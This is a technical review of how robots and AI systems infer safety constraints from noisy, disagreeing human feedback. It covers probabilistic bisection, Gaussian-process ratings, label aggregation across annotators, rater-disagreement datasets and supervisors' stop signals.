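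The 6% cap may also be too low. Wichmann and Hill say that an observer who lapses more often needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". That's reasonable for a motivated volunteer in a laboratory, but someone labelling robot clips all afternoon might lapse on one clip in ten. A designer can measure lapses by mixing in many clips with obvious answers, which psychologists call catch trials. With only a few, the estimate is too coarse. In *Psychophysics with children*, participants had 16 catch trials each, and a single error corresponded to an estimated lapse rate of 12.5%.

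Lapses may not be random either. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* argues that the same floor in the curve can appear when earlier trials influence later ones. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* attributes lapses to subjects trying out the other answer. If a labeller's slips depend on what they saw just before, the labels are no longer independent, and multiplying their likelihoods overstates the evidence they provide.

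### Choosing the next question

With a perfect labeller, the quickest way to find θ was to ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval. Probabilistic bisection adapts this method to a labeller who makes mistakes. The learner always asks about the median of the current posterior, the distance that θ is equally likely to lie above or below (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016, *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*). If each answer is right with probability p, the learner multiplies the probability density by 2p on the side the answer points to and by 2(1 − p) on the other side, then finds the new median.

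In the original problem, θ lies between 0 and 4 metres, and its true value is 1.3. Suppose p is 0.9 and the first label is wrong.

| Distance asked about | Label | Probability that θ is below 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | unsafe (wrong) | 10% |
| 2.89 m | safe | 18% |
| 2.40 m | safe | 32% |
| 2.12 m | safe | 58% |

Three correct answers are enough for the search to recover from the wrong label without anyone having to notice it, whereas ordinary halving would never have recovered. Each "safe" label leaves less probability above the distance asked about, so the medians move gradually down towards 2 metres, and the next question is about 1.71 metres.

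Noisy labels still slow the search. A label known to be correct halves the interval, which removes one bit of uncertainty. When labels are correct with probability p = 0.9, a question about the median removes 0.53 bits on average, so the search takes about twice as many labels. At p = 0.7, each question removes 0.12 bits on average, and the search takes more than eight times as many. If p really is constant, the medians approach the true θ exponentially fast.

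But p isn't constant if people find close cases hard, and bisection heads straight for the close cases. Near the limit the labeller is right barely more than half the time, while the learner goes on updating as if the answers were 90% reliable. Frazier and colleagues' solution is to repeat each question until one answer is far enough ahead. After m repetitions, the lead has to reach

$$\sqrt{2m\,\big(\ln(m+1)-\ln\alpha\big)},$$

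which keeps the chance of settling on the wrong side below α/2. For a 10% chance (α = 0.2), even a unanimous labeller has to answer eight times. One who is right 60% of the time would typically have to answer nearly 400 times. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to one over the square root of the total number of answers, so halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many.

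Their proof also requires repeated, independent answers to the same question. A program measuring a noisy quantity can supply those, but a person who sees the same clip eight times will remember it, so their answers won't be independent. Using eight different clips filmed at the same distance would bring the answers closer to independent.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes a cheaper approach for answers whose reliability varies with position. It spends most of its questions on Bayesian median queries, which narrow the search to a small region, and then runs a slower and more careful search there. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) uses this search and gives the number of answers it needs, up to a constant factor, as

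$$\frac{1}{\delta^{2}}\left(\ln n+(\ln n)^{2/3}\Big(\ln\frac1\kappa\Big)^{1/3}+\ln\frac1\kappa\right),$$

where n is the number of candidate distances, κ the accepted chance of failure and δ the tolerance. A finer grid costs little, since going from 100 candidates to 10,000 only doubles ln n. Halving δ quadruples the whole bill. And δ is a tolerance in probability, not in metres. With δ = 0.1, the search finds a place where the labeller says "unsafe" between 40% and 60% of the time, which is the true limit only if the labeller's own idea of the limit is right.

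Bisection also makes lapses harder to deal with. Prins found that the remaining bias was especially bad when an adaptive method chose the questions, and *Psychophysics with children* found adaptive estimates more vulnerable to lapses than a curve fitted afterwards. A likely reason is that nearly all the questions fall near the limit, where a lapse looks like an ordinary borderline error. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes a 2% lapse rate in its adaptive method rather than measuring the observer's.

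### Constraints over many variables

A constraint on a single distance is unusually easy to learn. If safety depends on distance, speed, approach angle and three other variables, a grid with 20 values of each has 64 million cells, and a labeller will label only a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore has to assume that similar situations are about equally safe.

A Gaussian process turns this assumption into a prior. It gives every situation a a hidden safety score g(a), and treats the scores of any set of situations as draws from a joint bell curve. A kernel sets how strongly two scores go together. The common squared exponential kernel makes the correlation

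$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-a'\rVert^{2}}{2\ell^{2}}\right).$$

With a length scale ℓ of 0.2 metres, the correlation is 0.88 between passes 10 centimetres apart, 0.14 between passes 40 centimetres apart, and practically zero between passes a metre apart. A label at one distance therefore shifts the estimate for similar distances but leaves the estimate for very different distances as uncertain as before.

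To connect scores to what people say, Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, proposed a threshold model for ordered categories. Thresholds b₁ < b₂ < … divide the scale of scores, and the chance that a person gives rating y is

$$P(y\mid a)=\Lambda\!\left(\frac{b_y-g(a)}{c}\right)-\Lambda\!\left(\frac{b_{y-1}-g(a)}{c}\right),$$

with b₀ = −∞ and the last threshold at +∞. The link function Λ is an S-shaped curve that turns a gap between score and threshold into a probability, and the noise scale c sets how blurred the categories are. With three ratings, thresholds at 0 and 1, c = 0.25 and the logistic curve for Λ, the model gives:

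| Safety score | "Unsafe" | "Borderline" | "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

With only two ratings, this model is the response curve without floors. Using a logistic curve for Λ makes up for the missing floors a little. A rating five standard deviations on the wrong side of a threshold has a probability of about 1 in 9,000 under the logistic curve, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under a normal curve with the same standard deviation, so the logistic learner overreacts less to a mistaken rating.

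### Approximating the posterior

When the unknowns are one limit and a few error rates, a program can try every combination of values on a grid. Four unknowns with 50 values each make about 6 million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. A Gaussian process has an unknown score for every situation, which is too many for a grid, and its posterior has no exact formula when the data are ratings instead of measurements.

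*Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) compares three ways to approximate the posterior. Laplace's method finds the most probable scores and fits a bell curve around that peak. Expectation propagation adjusts a bell curve label by label until its mean and spread match the posterior's as well as possible. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws random samples from the posterior. It becomes exact if it runs long enough, but it is often too slow to run between questions.

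They illustrate the difference with a single positive label and a wide prior (standard deviation 5). The explanation below assumes that "positive" means safe and that scores below zero are unsafe.

| Method | Chance that the situation is unsafe | Chance that a second label there is "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6% | 91% |
| Expectation propagation | 10% | 88% |
| Laplace | 21% | 77% |

The true posterior is lopsided because the label nearly rules out very negative scores but barely constrains how positive the score is. Laplace's method centers its bell curve on the posterior's peak, which is close to zero, while most of the probability lies well above it. Kuss and Rasmussen call the resulting predictions "overly cautious", meaning too close to 50%. These predictions can still be incautious about safety, because after an "unsafe" label the same error makes the situation look more acceptable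 than it should.

### An exoskeleton that avoids bad gaits

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, tried this approach on people. Their subjects walked inside Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton for the legs, and rated each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the user never wanted to repeat it. These gaits form the region of avoidance, and the threshold b₁ is its boundary.

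A gait had four settings: step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolled and pitched. Dividing these into 10, 7, 5 and 5 steps gave 1,750 possible gaits. Before each trial, the program considered a random 500 of them and kept those that satisfied

$$\hat g(a)+\lambda\,\hat\sigma(a)>b_1,$$

where ĝ is the estimated score and σ̂ its standard deviation under the posterior, found by Laplace's method. In the human trials λ was 0.45. That is an optimistic rule, since it allows a gait with only a one-in-three chance of being outside the region of avoidance. With λ = −0.45, the chance would have to be at least two in three. Li, Tucker and colleagues accept a few bad gaits because a user can put up with them occasionally, which would not be true of a robot that might hit someone.

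From the remaining gaits, the program chose the one whose rating it expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the scores. To compare gaits, it computed its uncertainty about the user's answer and subtracted how uncertain the user was likely to be. Under the flip model, the user is equally unreliable everywhere, so this rule picks the median, as bisection does. With a response curve, the rule tends to avoid questions that the user could answer only by guessing.

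In simulations on 50 artificial score functions, a lower λ led to fewer visits to the region of avoidance. With λ at −0.45, predictions outside that region were about as accurate as when the program could sample anywhere, and slightly more accurate for ratings. Noisier feedback made learning slower.

Three people without disabilities then each rated 30 gaits for training and 10 more to check the predictions. They could also say whether they preferred a gait to the one before. Most of the predicted ratings were within one category of the actual rating. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the check left out gaits that the program predicted would be very bad, and a program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of "bad", "neutral" and "good" every time. Leaving those gaits out was considerate to the participants, but it means we can't tell from the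 human trials how many acceptable gaits the program wrongly avoided.

According to the estimated scores, all three users strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The experiment shows that the method can run on real ratings, but it gives little evidence about how accurately the method finds a boundary, because it had only three users and covered less than 2% of the possible gaits.

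### Where the noise level comes from

Recent papers apply similar Bayesian methods to other kinds of evidence. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints of varying severity from a ranking of groups of demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to choose where the next demonstration should start and end, and requires both points to be safe with at least a set probability. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) learns from videos of what people avoid, using a prior from a language model about which objects are dangerous together. Such a prior could also help when there are few labels, for instance by raising the estimated probability that a "safe" label beside a hot stove is wrong.

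Feldman and colleagues use explicit stops but no noise model. Their guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which sets a warning threshold by checking it against examples the viewer has already judged.

Noise is easier to estimate for engineers who tune machines under safety limits than for designers of systems that learn from people. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) reviews methods in which the learner measures a safety quantity with error, and several of them assume that the size of the error is known. That's often reasonable for a sensor, because an engineer can repeat the same measurement many times and look at the spread. For human feedback, designers mostly choose the noise level themselves. *POLAR*, a toolbox for learning from users' feedback, sets the noise higher for ratings than for comparisons because earlier studies found ratings less reliable,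 but that finding determines only which value should be larger. Li, Tucker and colleagues also chose their noise scales and thresholds in advance. They describe the users' ratings as very noisy and propose a separate study to measure the noise.

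## How should labels from people who disagree be combined?

The right way to combine conflicting labels depends on why people disagree, which the labels alone don't show. Suppose three people watch a recording of a robot, and one calls it unsafe while the other two call it safe. Perhaps the robot drove over a loose cable that only one of them noticed. Then there is one true safety boundary, and the designer has to work out whose labels to trust. Or perhaps all three saw the robot pass someone at 1.4 metres, and one thinks people deserve more room. Then the labellers hold different boundaries, and the designer has to choose among them.

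### One boundary, unequal labellers

The idea of a single boundary is most convincing when the correct label is a matter of fact. If two radiologists disagree about whether a mammogram shows a cancer, one of them is wrong. In such cases, a majority vote wastes information because it gives careful and careless labellers equal weight.

Dawid and Skene proposed a remedy in 1979, for estimating patients' true responses from the answers on record, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. In their model, every case has a hidden true label and every labeller has a fixed table of error probabilities. With only two labels, the table for labeller j comes down to a miss rate m_j and a false alarm rate f_j. If a share u of all cases is unsafe, the odds that a particular case is unsafe are

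$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{labels})}=\frac{u}{1-u}\ \prod_{j\ \text{said "unsafe"}}\frac{1-m_j}{f_j}\ \prod_{j\ \text{said "safe"}}\frac{m_j}{1-f_j}.$$

Nobody knows the error rates or the true labels, so the program estimates them in turn. It first treats the majority vote as the truth and counts each labeller's errors against it. It then puts those error rates into the formula to get a new probability for every case, and uses the probabilities to count the errors again. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation.

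As an invented example, let Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same 1,000 clips.

| Who said "unsafe" | Clips |
|---|---|
| All three | 65 |
| Ana and Ben | 44 |
| Ana and Cleo | 44 |
| Ben and Cleo | 9 |
| Only Ana | 43 |
| Only Ben | 42 |
| Only Cleo | 42 |
| Nobody | 711 |

Majority vote treats all 43 of Ana's lone objections as false alarms. It also implies that Ben and Cleo each miss 27% of hazards. If they miss them independently, both will miss the same hazard about 7% of the time, so some of Ana's lone objections must be correct. After the first round, the program gives each objection a 23% chance of being correct. That raises its estimates of Ben's and Cleo's miss rates, which raises the chance further, and it passes 50% in the seventh round.

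| Estimate | Majority vote taken as truth | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clips that are unsafe | 16% | 20% |
| Ana: m and f | 6% and 5% | 10% and 2% |
| Ben and Cleo: m and f | 27% and 5% | 40% and 5% |
| Chance that a clip only Ana objects to is unsafe | 23% | 67% |

Ana's label therefore outweighs the other two. If only Ben labels the clip unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe is 11%. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that such a fitted model amounts to a weighted vote. Taking logarithms of the formula gives the weights. Ana's "unsafe" counts for +3.8, each "safe" from Ben and Cleo counts for −0.9, and the rarity of hazards counts for −1.4. The total is about +0.7, and a total above zero means "unsafe".

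Three labellers are the minimum here, because their labels can form eight patterns, which gives seven independent frequencies, exactly as many as there are unknowns (u and three pairs of error rates). Two labellers would give three frequencies for five unknowns. Even with enough labellers, the original procedure had no guarantee of finding the right answer, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) lists later methods that have one under certain conditions. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) found that separate error tables can overfit on small data sets, and lets labellers partly share a table instead. Bayesian versions, which *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reviews, put priors on the error tables or group labellers with similar habits.

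### When labellers share a blind spot

The model makes two assumptions, both set out in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021). The first is that a labeller's error rates are the same for every case of the same true class. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that this ignores how hard each case is. The second is that, once the true label is fixed, one labeller's error doesn't make another's more likely. This second assumption allowed the program to accept Ana's label, but it fails when labellers overlook the same things.

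In another hypothetical set of 1,000 clips, 100 show obvious hazards, and each labeller independently catches 90% of them. Another 100 show a loose cable that Ana always spots but Ben and Cleo can't see because it lies outside the picture on their screens. The remaining 800 are safe. Each labeller raises false alarms on 2% of the clips where they see nothing wrong.

The model can now fit the labels perfectly by treating the cable clips as safe. It estimates that Ana raises false alarms on 13% of safe clips and that her lone objections have a 0.8% chance of being correct, when in fact 86% of them are. More labels from the same three people wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model would fit those too. The designer could find it with a few test clips known to contain a loose cable.

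The same method can therefore favour a careful labeller over a careless majority, or discount a labeller who sees what the others can't. Which of these happens depends on whether the others' misses are independent, and that is hard to assume when they had the same training, instructions and camera.

### Several boundaries

Some disagreements would remain even if every rater noticed everything. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists calibrated their ratings together for 90 minutes, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and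 researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

Raters agreed least on whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, and explained in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, deserved a high mark. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which follows neither psychiatrist's rule.

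The Dawid–Skene model would give the first psychiatrist's scores almost no weight, because someone who gives nearly every answer the same score provides little information about which answers are better. But the interview shows that the psychiatrist was applying a clear rule, which the answers rarely met. This is good evidence that consistent labellers can look like noisy ones.

The paper is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because it had only three raters, who explained their reasons after finishing the ratings. Disagreement was larger for answers that might support suicidal thoughts than for answers about ADHD, but the gap in average deviation was only 0.14 points. The harm ratings are also hard to interpret because the paper describes their scales in two opposite ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm.

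### A threshold for every labeller

A Bayesian multilevel model can represent several boundaries without treating each labeller as a complete stranger. In the robot example, let labeller j, who belongs to group g, want a minimum distance of θ_j metres:

$$\theta_j\sim N(\mu_g,\tau^2),\qquad \mu_g\sim N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad P(j\text{ says "unsafe"}\mid x)=F\!\left(\frac{\theta_j-x}{s}\right).$$

Each labeller's threshold comes from a bell curve around their group's average, μ_g, and the group averages come from a bell curve around the overall average, μ. The spread τ measures how much people differ within groups, and σ measures how much groups differ from one another. F is the response curve from the previous section, so each person's labels may also be noisy.

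The model estimates a new labeller's threshold partly from the group average, which has less influence as the labeller provides more labels, and eventually hardly any. Suppose the group average is 1.3 metres with τ = 0.2, and a labeller's first few labels point to 1.7 metres, give or take 0.2. The two sources are equally precise, so the estimate is 1.5 metres. If further labels still point to 1.7 metres but narrow the uncertainty to 0.05, the estimate moves to 1.68 metres.

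But these formulas don't guarantee that μ is the correct distance. A labeller with a high θ_j may have a stricter standard or may misjudge distances, and either would produce the same labels. One way to tell which is to show labellers what the others noticed. If Ben changes his label after someone points out the cable, he made an error. If he still thinks 1.4 metres is enough after hearing the argument for 1.6, he probably has a different standard. Labellers who contradict themselves from one day to the next add noise in either case.

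### What 100,000 safety ratings show

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built for studying differences in how people judge safety. It contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 70 people in the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations, and the same 123 people in the United States rated all of the other 350. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 of those 123 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, so some of the disagreement in the raw data plainly came from carelessness.

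Each rater answered 16 or 24 questions about different kinds of harm, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. This rule increases false alarms. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to each of 16 questions 2% of the time, independently, 28% of harmless conversations would be marked unsafe. Even so, the crowd was more lenient than the experts. In the set of 350 conversations, the crowd's majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34%. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The crowd may have missed hazards, or the experts may have applied company rules that most people don't share.

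*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) fitted multilevel models to about 101,000 ratings from 252 of the DICES raters. The models placed each rating on a hidden scale of perceived danger by adding an offset for the rater, an offset for the conversation and the effects of group membership. Thresholds on this scale separated "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe".

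Ethnicity and gender on their own had no clear effect, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity, though there were only ten of them. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. Age also had a strong effect in the models, but the paper contradicts itself about whether older or younger raters were stricter.

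These group effects help explain who disagrees, but they add little to prediction once the model accounts for individual raters. A model with only offsets for raters and conversations explained about 59% of the variation. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%.

Later studies found similar results. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that agreement in DICES is 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and that demographics predict the ratings only weakly. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. Agreement was again 0.24. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with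 probability 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57. Both probabilities would be 0.50 if the groups did not differ.

Those figures concern harm to the rater. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful other people would find the same images, the two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image safety, also found more agreement about harm to others than about harm to oneself. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on whose safety raters are asked about, which a designer can decide before labeling begins.

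None of this measures agreement about ordinary AI output, because DICES used deliberate provocations and Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that had already divided raters. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three annotators checked 152 answers, half of which an automatic judge had labelled safe and half unsafe. Each annotator changed at most three of the 76 "safe" verdicts, but they changed five, seven and fifteen of the 76 "unsafe" ones. This looks more like the annotators having different thresholds for calling an answer unsafe than like random error, which would probably have affected both halves.

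Demographic averages are also a poor guide to any one person. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules that different annotators and groups seem to follow, but warns against treating group patterns as causal or using them to predict an individual's decisions.

### Different goals, one safety rule

People can also disagree about what a robot should do while agreeing about what it must never do. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to recover such a shared rule from comparisons that reflect both the rule and personal preferences. They assume that each person judges a run by a personal reward plus a common penalty of K for every unsafe step. If K is more than twice the largest total that personal rewards could contribute to a run, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a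 single reward learned from unlimited comparisons will then rank all safe runs above all unsafe ones.

That reward also reflects the crowd's goals. If most of the data come from people who want a robot to go slowly, the learned reward will favour slow runs even in a new task that calls for speed. Lin and Brown therefore learn a separate policy, or "skill", for each kind of user instead of one reward. They infer each person's kind from that person's comparisons. A second policy then switches between the skills to earn as much reward as possible in the new task. Since every user disliked unsafe runs, none of the skills should contain unsafe steps.

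They tested two versions in six simulated environments. In the averages below, a reward of 1 equals the reward of an algorithm that knew the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of an algorithm that ignored safety.

| Method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Add one reward learned from the whole crowd | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combine skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
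| Combine skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Know the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |

An environment called Reach was an exception to the average. There, the first version had a cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the single learned reward. Skills helped most when one kind of user supplied ten times as much data as the others. With skills, average reward and cost then worsened by less than 0.02, while the single-reward method lost at least 0.1.

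A program generated all the preferences, using the same safety rule for every simulated user. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, safety costs rose while task reward hardly changed, so a designer who watched only the reward wouldn't notice the damage. The experiments show that a program can separate a shared safety rule from conflicting goals, but they give no evidence about people who disagree about the rule itself.

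### When a minority sees the hazard

In one DICES conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, but only 36% of the 25 White raters did. At those rates, a pool of only Black and White raters would have an "unsafe" majority only if more than about 41% of them were Black. Some White raters may have missed the reference, and others may have understood it and not minded. In either case, the majority label depends on which raters were recruited.

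Learning from comparisons also averages people's views. According to a 2024 result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, on which Lin and Brown rely, a single Bradley–Terry score ranks options by the share of alternatives they beat, averaged over people. Suppose 80% of people rank three routes as fast, medium, slow. The other 20% know that the fast route crosses a loose cable, and rank them medium, slow, fast. On average, the fast route beats 1.6 of its two alternatives and the medium route beats 1.2, so the learned reward ranks the dangerous route first. The medium route would rank first only if more than a third of the people knew about the cable.

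When two groups want different minimum distances, the average can be too close for people in both. If 80% of people want about 1.2 metres and 20% want about 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, the overall average is 1.28 metres. That is too close for a fifth of the first group and nearly everyone in the second.

A designer could instead obey the strictest labeller. This protects someone who is alone in objecting, but it also makes every false alarm binding. Ramakrishnan and colleagues could treat a single "unacceptable" label as decisive only because their labeller raised no false alarms. The limit also tends to get stricter as the designer hires more labellers. If labellers' thresholds average 1.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, the strictest of ten will want about 1.6 metres and the strictest of a hundred about 1.8.

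A third rule forbids any behaviour that a majority of at least one group rejects. To compare the three rules, suppose one group flags a certain hazard 90% of the time, while the other flags it only 5% of the time, the same rate at which both groups flag safe behaviour. For the first two rules, suppose that two of the ten labellers belong to the group that usually spots the hazard.

| Rule | Flags the hazard | Flags safe behaviour |
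|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten | 0.03% | almost never |
| Any one of the ten | 99% | 40% |
| Majority in either of two groups of five | 99% | 0.2% |

The group rule looks far better only because the designer knew which groups to form. If each group of five contained just one person who could see the hazard, the rule would catch it less than 3% of the time. Age, gender and ethnicity predict safety ratings weakly, so groups based on them may well split up the people who know about a particular danger. For a loose cable, it might be more useful to put electricians in one group and everyone else in another.

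With group thresholds, the designer must also choose whom the limit should satisfy, a choice that a majority vote hides. In the example with the two preferred distances, a limit of 1.73 metres would satisfy 90% of the stricter group, but the robot would keep half a metre further away than most people want. If the robot can recognise the person it is approaching, it can use that person's own limit, as with Xie and colleagues' restaurant diners. In a crowded corridor, it has to use one limit for everyone. The designer can use the labels to estimate how many people each limit would leave dissatisfied, but has to decide how many is acceptable without them.

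## What can be inferred from a stop or a correction?

Someone who stops a moving robot is usually reacting to what they expect it to do next, whereas someone who labels a recording judges behaviour that has already happened. Pressing the button also takes a moment, so the robot's position at the stop is seldom exactly where the danger began.

### Early stops and late stops

Suppose the robot that must stay 1.3 metres from people approaches someone at 1 metre per second. A supervisor who decides to stop it at the limit, and takes 0.7 seconds to react, stops it at 0.6 metres. Another supervisor sees where the robot is heading, decides to stop it when it is 2.5 metres away, and stops it at 1.8. A program that took the robot's stopping distance as the limit would learn a distance far too short from the first supervisor and too long from the second.

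Let b be the extra margin a supervisor likes to leave, T the number of seconds of warning they try to allow, and τ their reaction time. If the robot moves at speed v and halts at once, it stops at a distance of

$$x_{\text{stop}}=\theta+b+v\,(T-\tau).$$

A designer could infer T − τ from stops at several speeds, and it is positive if the person anticipates by more than their reaction time. The designer could also infer the sum θ + b, but not the limit θ and the margin b separately. To separate them, the designer could show the same person still pictures of the robot at different distances, since labelling a picture requires neither quick reactions nor a prediction.

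### A formula for the chance of a stop

Poletti and colleagues model anticipation by making the chance of a stop depend on the cost that lies ahead:

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\!\Big(-\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\Big).$$

The policy π is the one the supervisor believes the robot is following. The factor γ describes how far ahead the supervisor looks, and can differ from the discount factor in the robot's own task. The number α describes how readily the supervisor stops the robot. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), a poster on the same work, calls α the supervisor's "worriedness".

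With α = 1 and a single unit of cost ahead, the chance of a stop at each step is as follows.

| Steps until the hazard | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 42% |
| 10 | 10% | 52% |
| 5 | 28% | 58% |
| 1 | 55% | 62% |
| 0 | 63% | 63% |

The supervisor could stop the robot at any step, so small probabilities of a stop at each step add up. If the robot starts far away and heads straight for the hazard, half of all stops come at least about nine steps before it when γ = 0.8, and at least 127 steps before it when γ = 0.97. For the same reason, α depends on the length of a time step. A designer who doubles the number of steps per second has to roughly halve α to describe the same person.

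The formula allows for early stops but not late ones. Once the robot has passed the hazard and no other hazard lies ahead, the probability of a stop is zero. If the robot brushes past someone and the supervisor stops it a second later in an empty corridor, the learner has to infer some danger further along the corridor. Spreading each stop over the preceding second or two would avoid this, but the designer would need to estimate the supervisor's reaction time.

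### A cautious person or a dangerous place?

In the formula, α only multiplies the cost, so a supervisor with α = 1 watching a hazard of cost 1 behaves exactly like one with α = 0.2 watching a hazard of cost 5. The learner can't distinguish these two cases from one supervisor's stops, however many it observes, so it has to fix α or rely on its prior.

A calm supervisor can lead Poletti and colleagues' learner to accept a serious hazard, because the learner chooses the policy with the highest reward minus estimated cost instead of keeping cost under a separate limit. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 units of reward and crosses a hazard of cost 5, and the supervisor is calm, with an α of 0.2. A learner that assumes α = 1 estimates the cost at 1 and takes the shortcut for an apparent net gain of 2, but the true result is a loss of 2.

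Relative costs are easier to learn. If one person watches two hazards under the same conditions, a learner can infer from the stops how much worse one hazard is than the other, whatever α is. If two people watch the same runs, it can infer how much readier one is to intervene. With one unit of cost ten steps ahead and γ = 0.97, a supervisor with α = 0.5 stops the robot at the current step 31% of the time, and one with α = 2 stops it 77% of the time. The learner can work out that the second is four times as worried, but not which level of worry is right. A designer could set the scale by observing stops for a hazard of known cost.

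A supervisor's γ is easier to infer, because it affects how stops are spread along the robot's approach to a hazard. With each step closer, the expected cost rises by 25% if γ = 0.8 but by only 3% if γ = 0.97. Stops at many distances from the same hazard can show which value is closer to the supervisor's, provided the supervisor judges the robot's path correctly.

### What silence contributes

The supervisor lets a step pass with probability exp(−α × expected cost), the exponential term in the formula. A learner multiplies these probabilities together over a run, so a long run without a stop can be strong evidence that there is no hazard. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that a spot has a hazard of cost 1, and the robot drives onto it from ten steps away without being stopped. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the chance of seeing no stop if the hazard were real is about 1%, so this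 single pass lowers the probability of a hazard from 50% to about 1%.

That is far too confident if the supervisor might have been looking elsewhere. If they pay no attention on one run in ten, the chance of silence despite a hazard rises to about 11%, and the learner should still put the chance of a hazard at 10%. A second silent run would lower the chance of a hazard to about 1%, but only if the supervisor's lapses of attention are independent between runs.

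The algorithm on Tschiatschek and colleagues' poster adds every step without a stop to the set of safe examples, even if the run later ends in a stop. This is consistent with the formula, since a step without a stop is mild evidence of low cost, and the later stop counters it. But reaction time adds another error, because the program records several more steps as safe during the second in which a supervisor has noticed the danger and is reaching for the button.

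### Testing the formula

Poletti and colleagues first tested their method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. A small robot had to reach a goal on a plane with five fixed hazards. They trained it for 500 epochs to reach the goal quickly, then gave it 100 interactions with a simulated teacher, which provided ten pieces of feedback each time. The teacher followed the formula with α = 1 and γ = 0.8. Afterwards, the robot collected about five times as much reward as the best of three robots trained for 500, 2,500 or 5,500 epochs without feedback about hazards.

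The more cautious robot earned more. According to the poster, the environment reset whenever a robot reached a hazard, so robots that ignored hazards kept losing their progress, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The experiment doesn't compare the method with other ways of learning a constraint.

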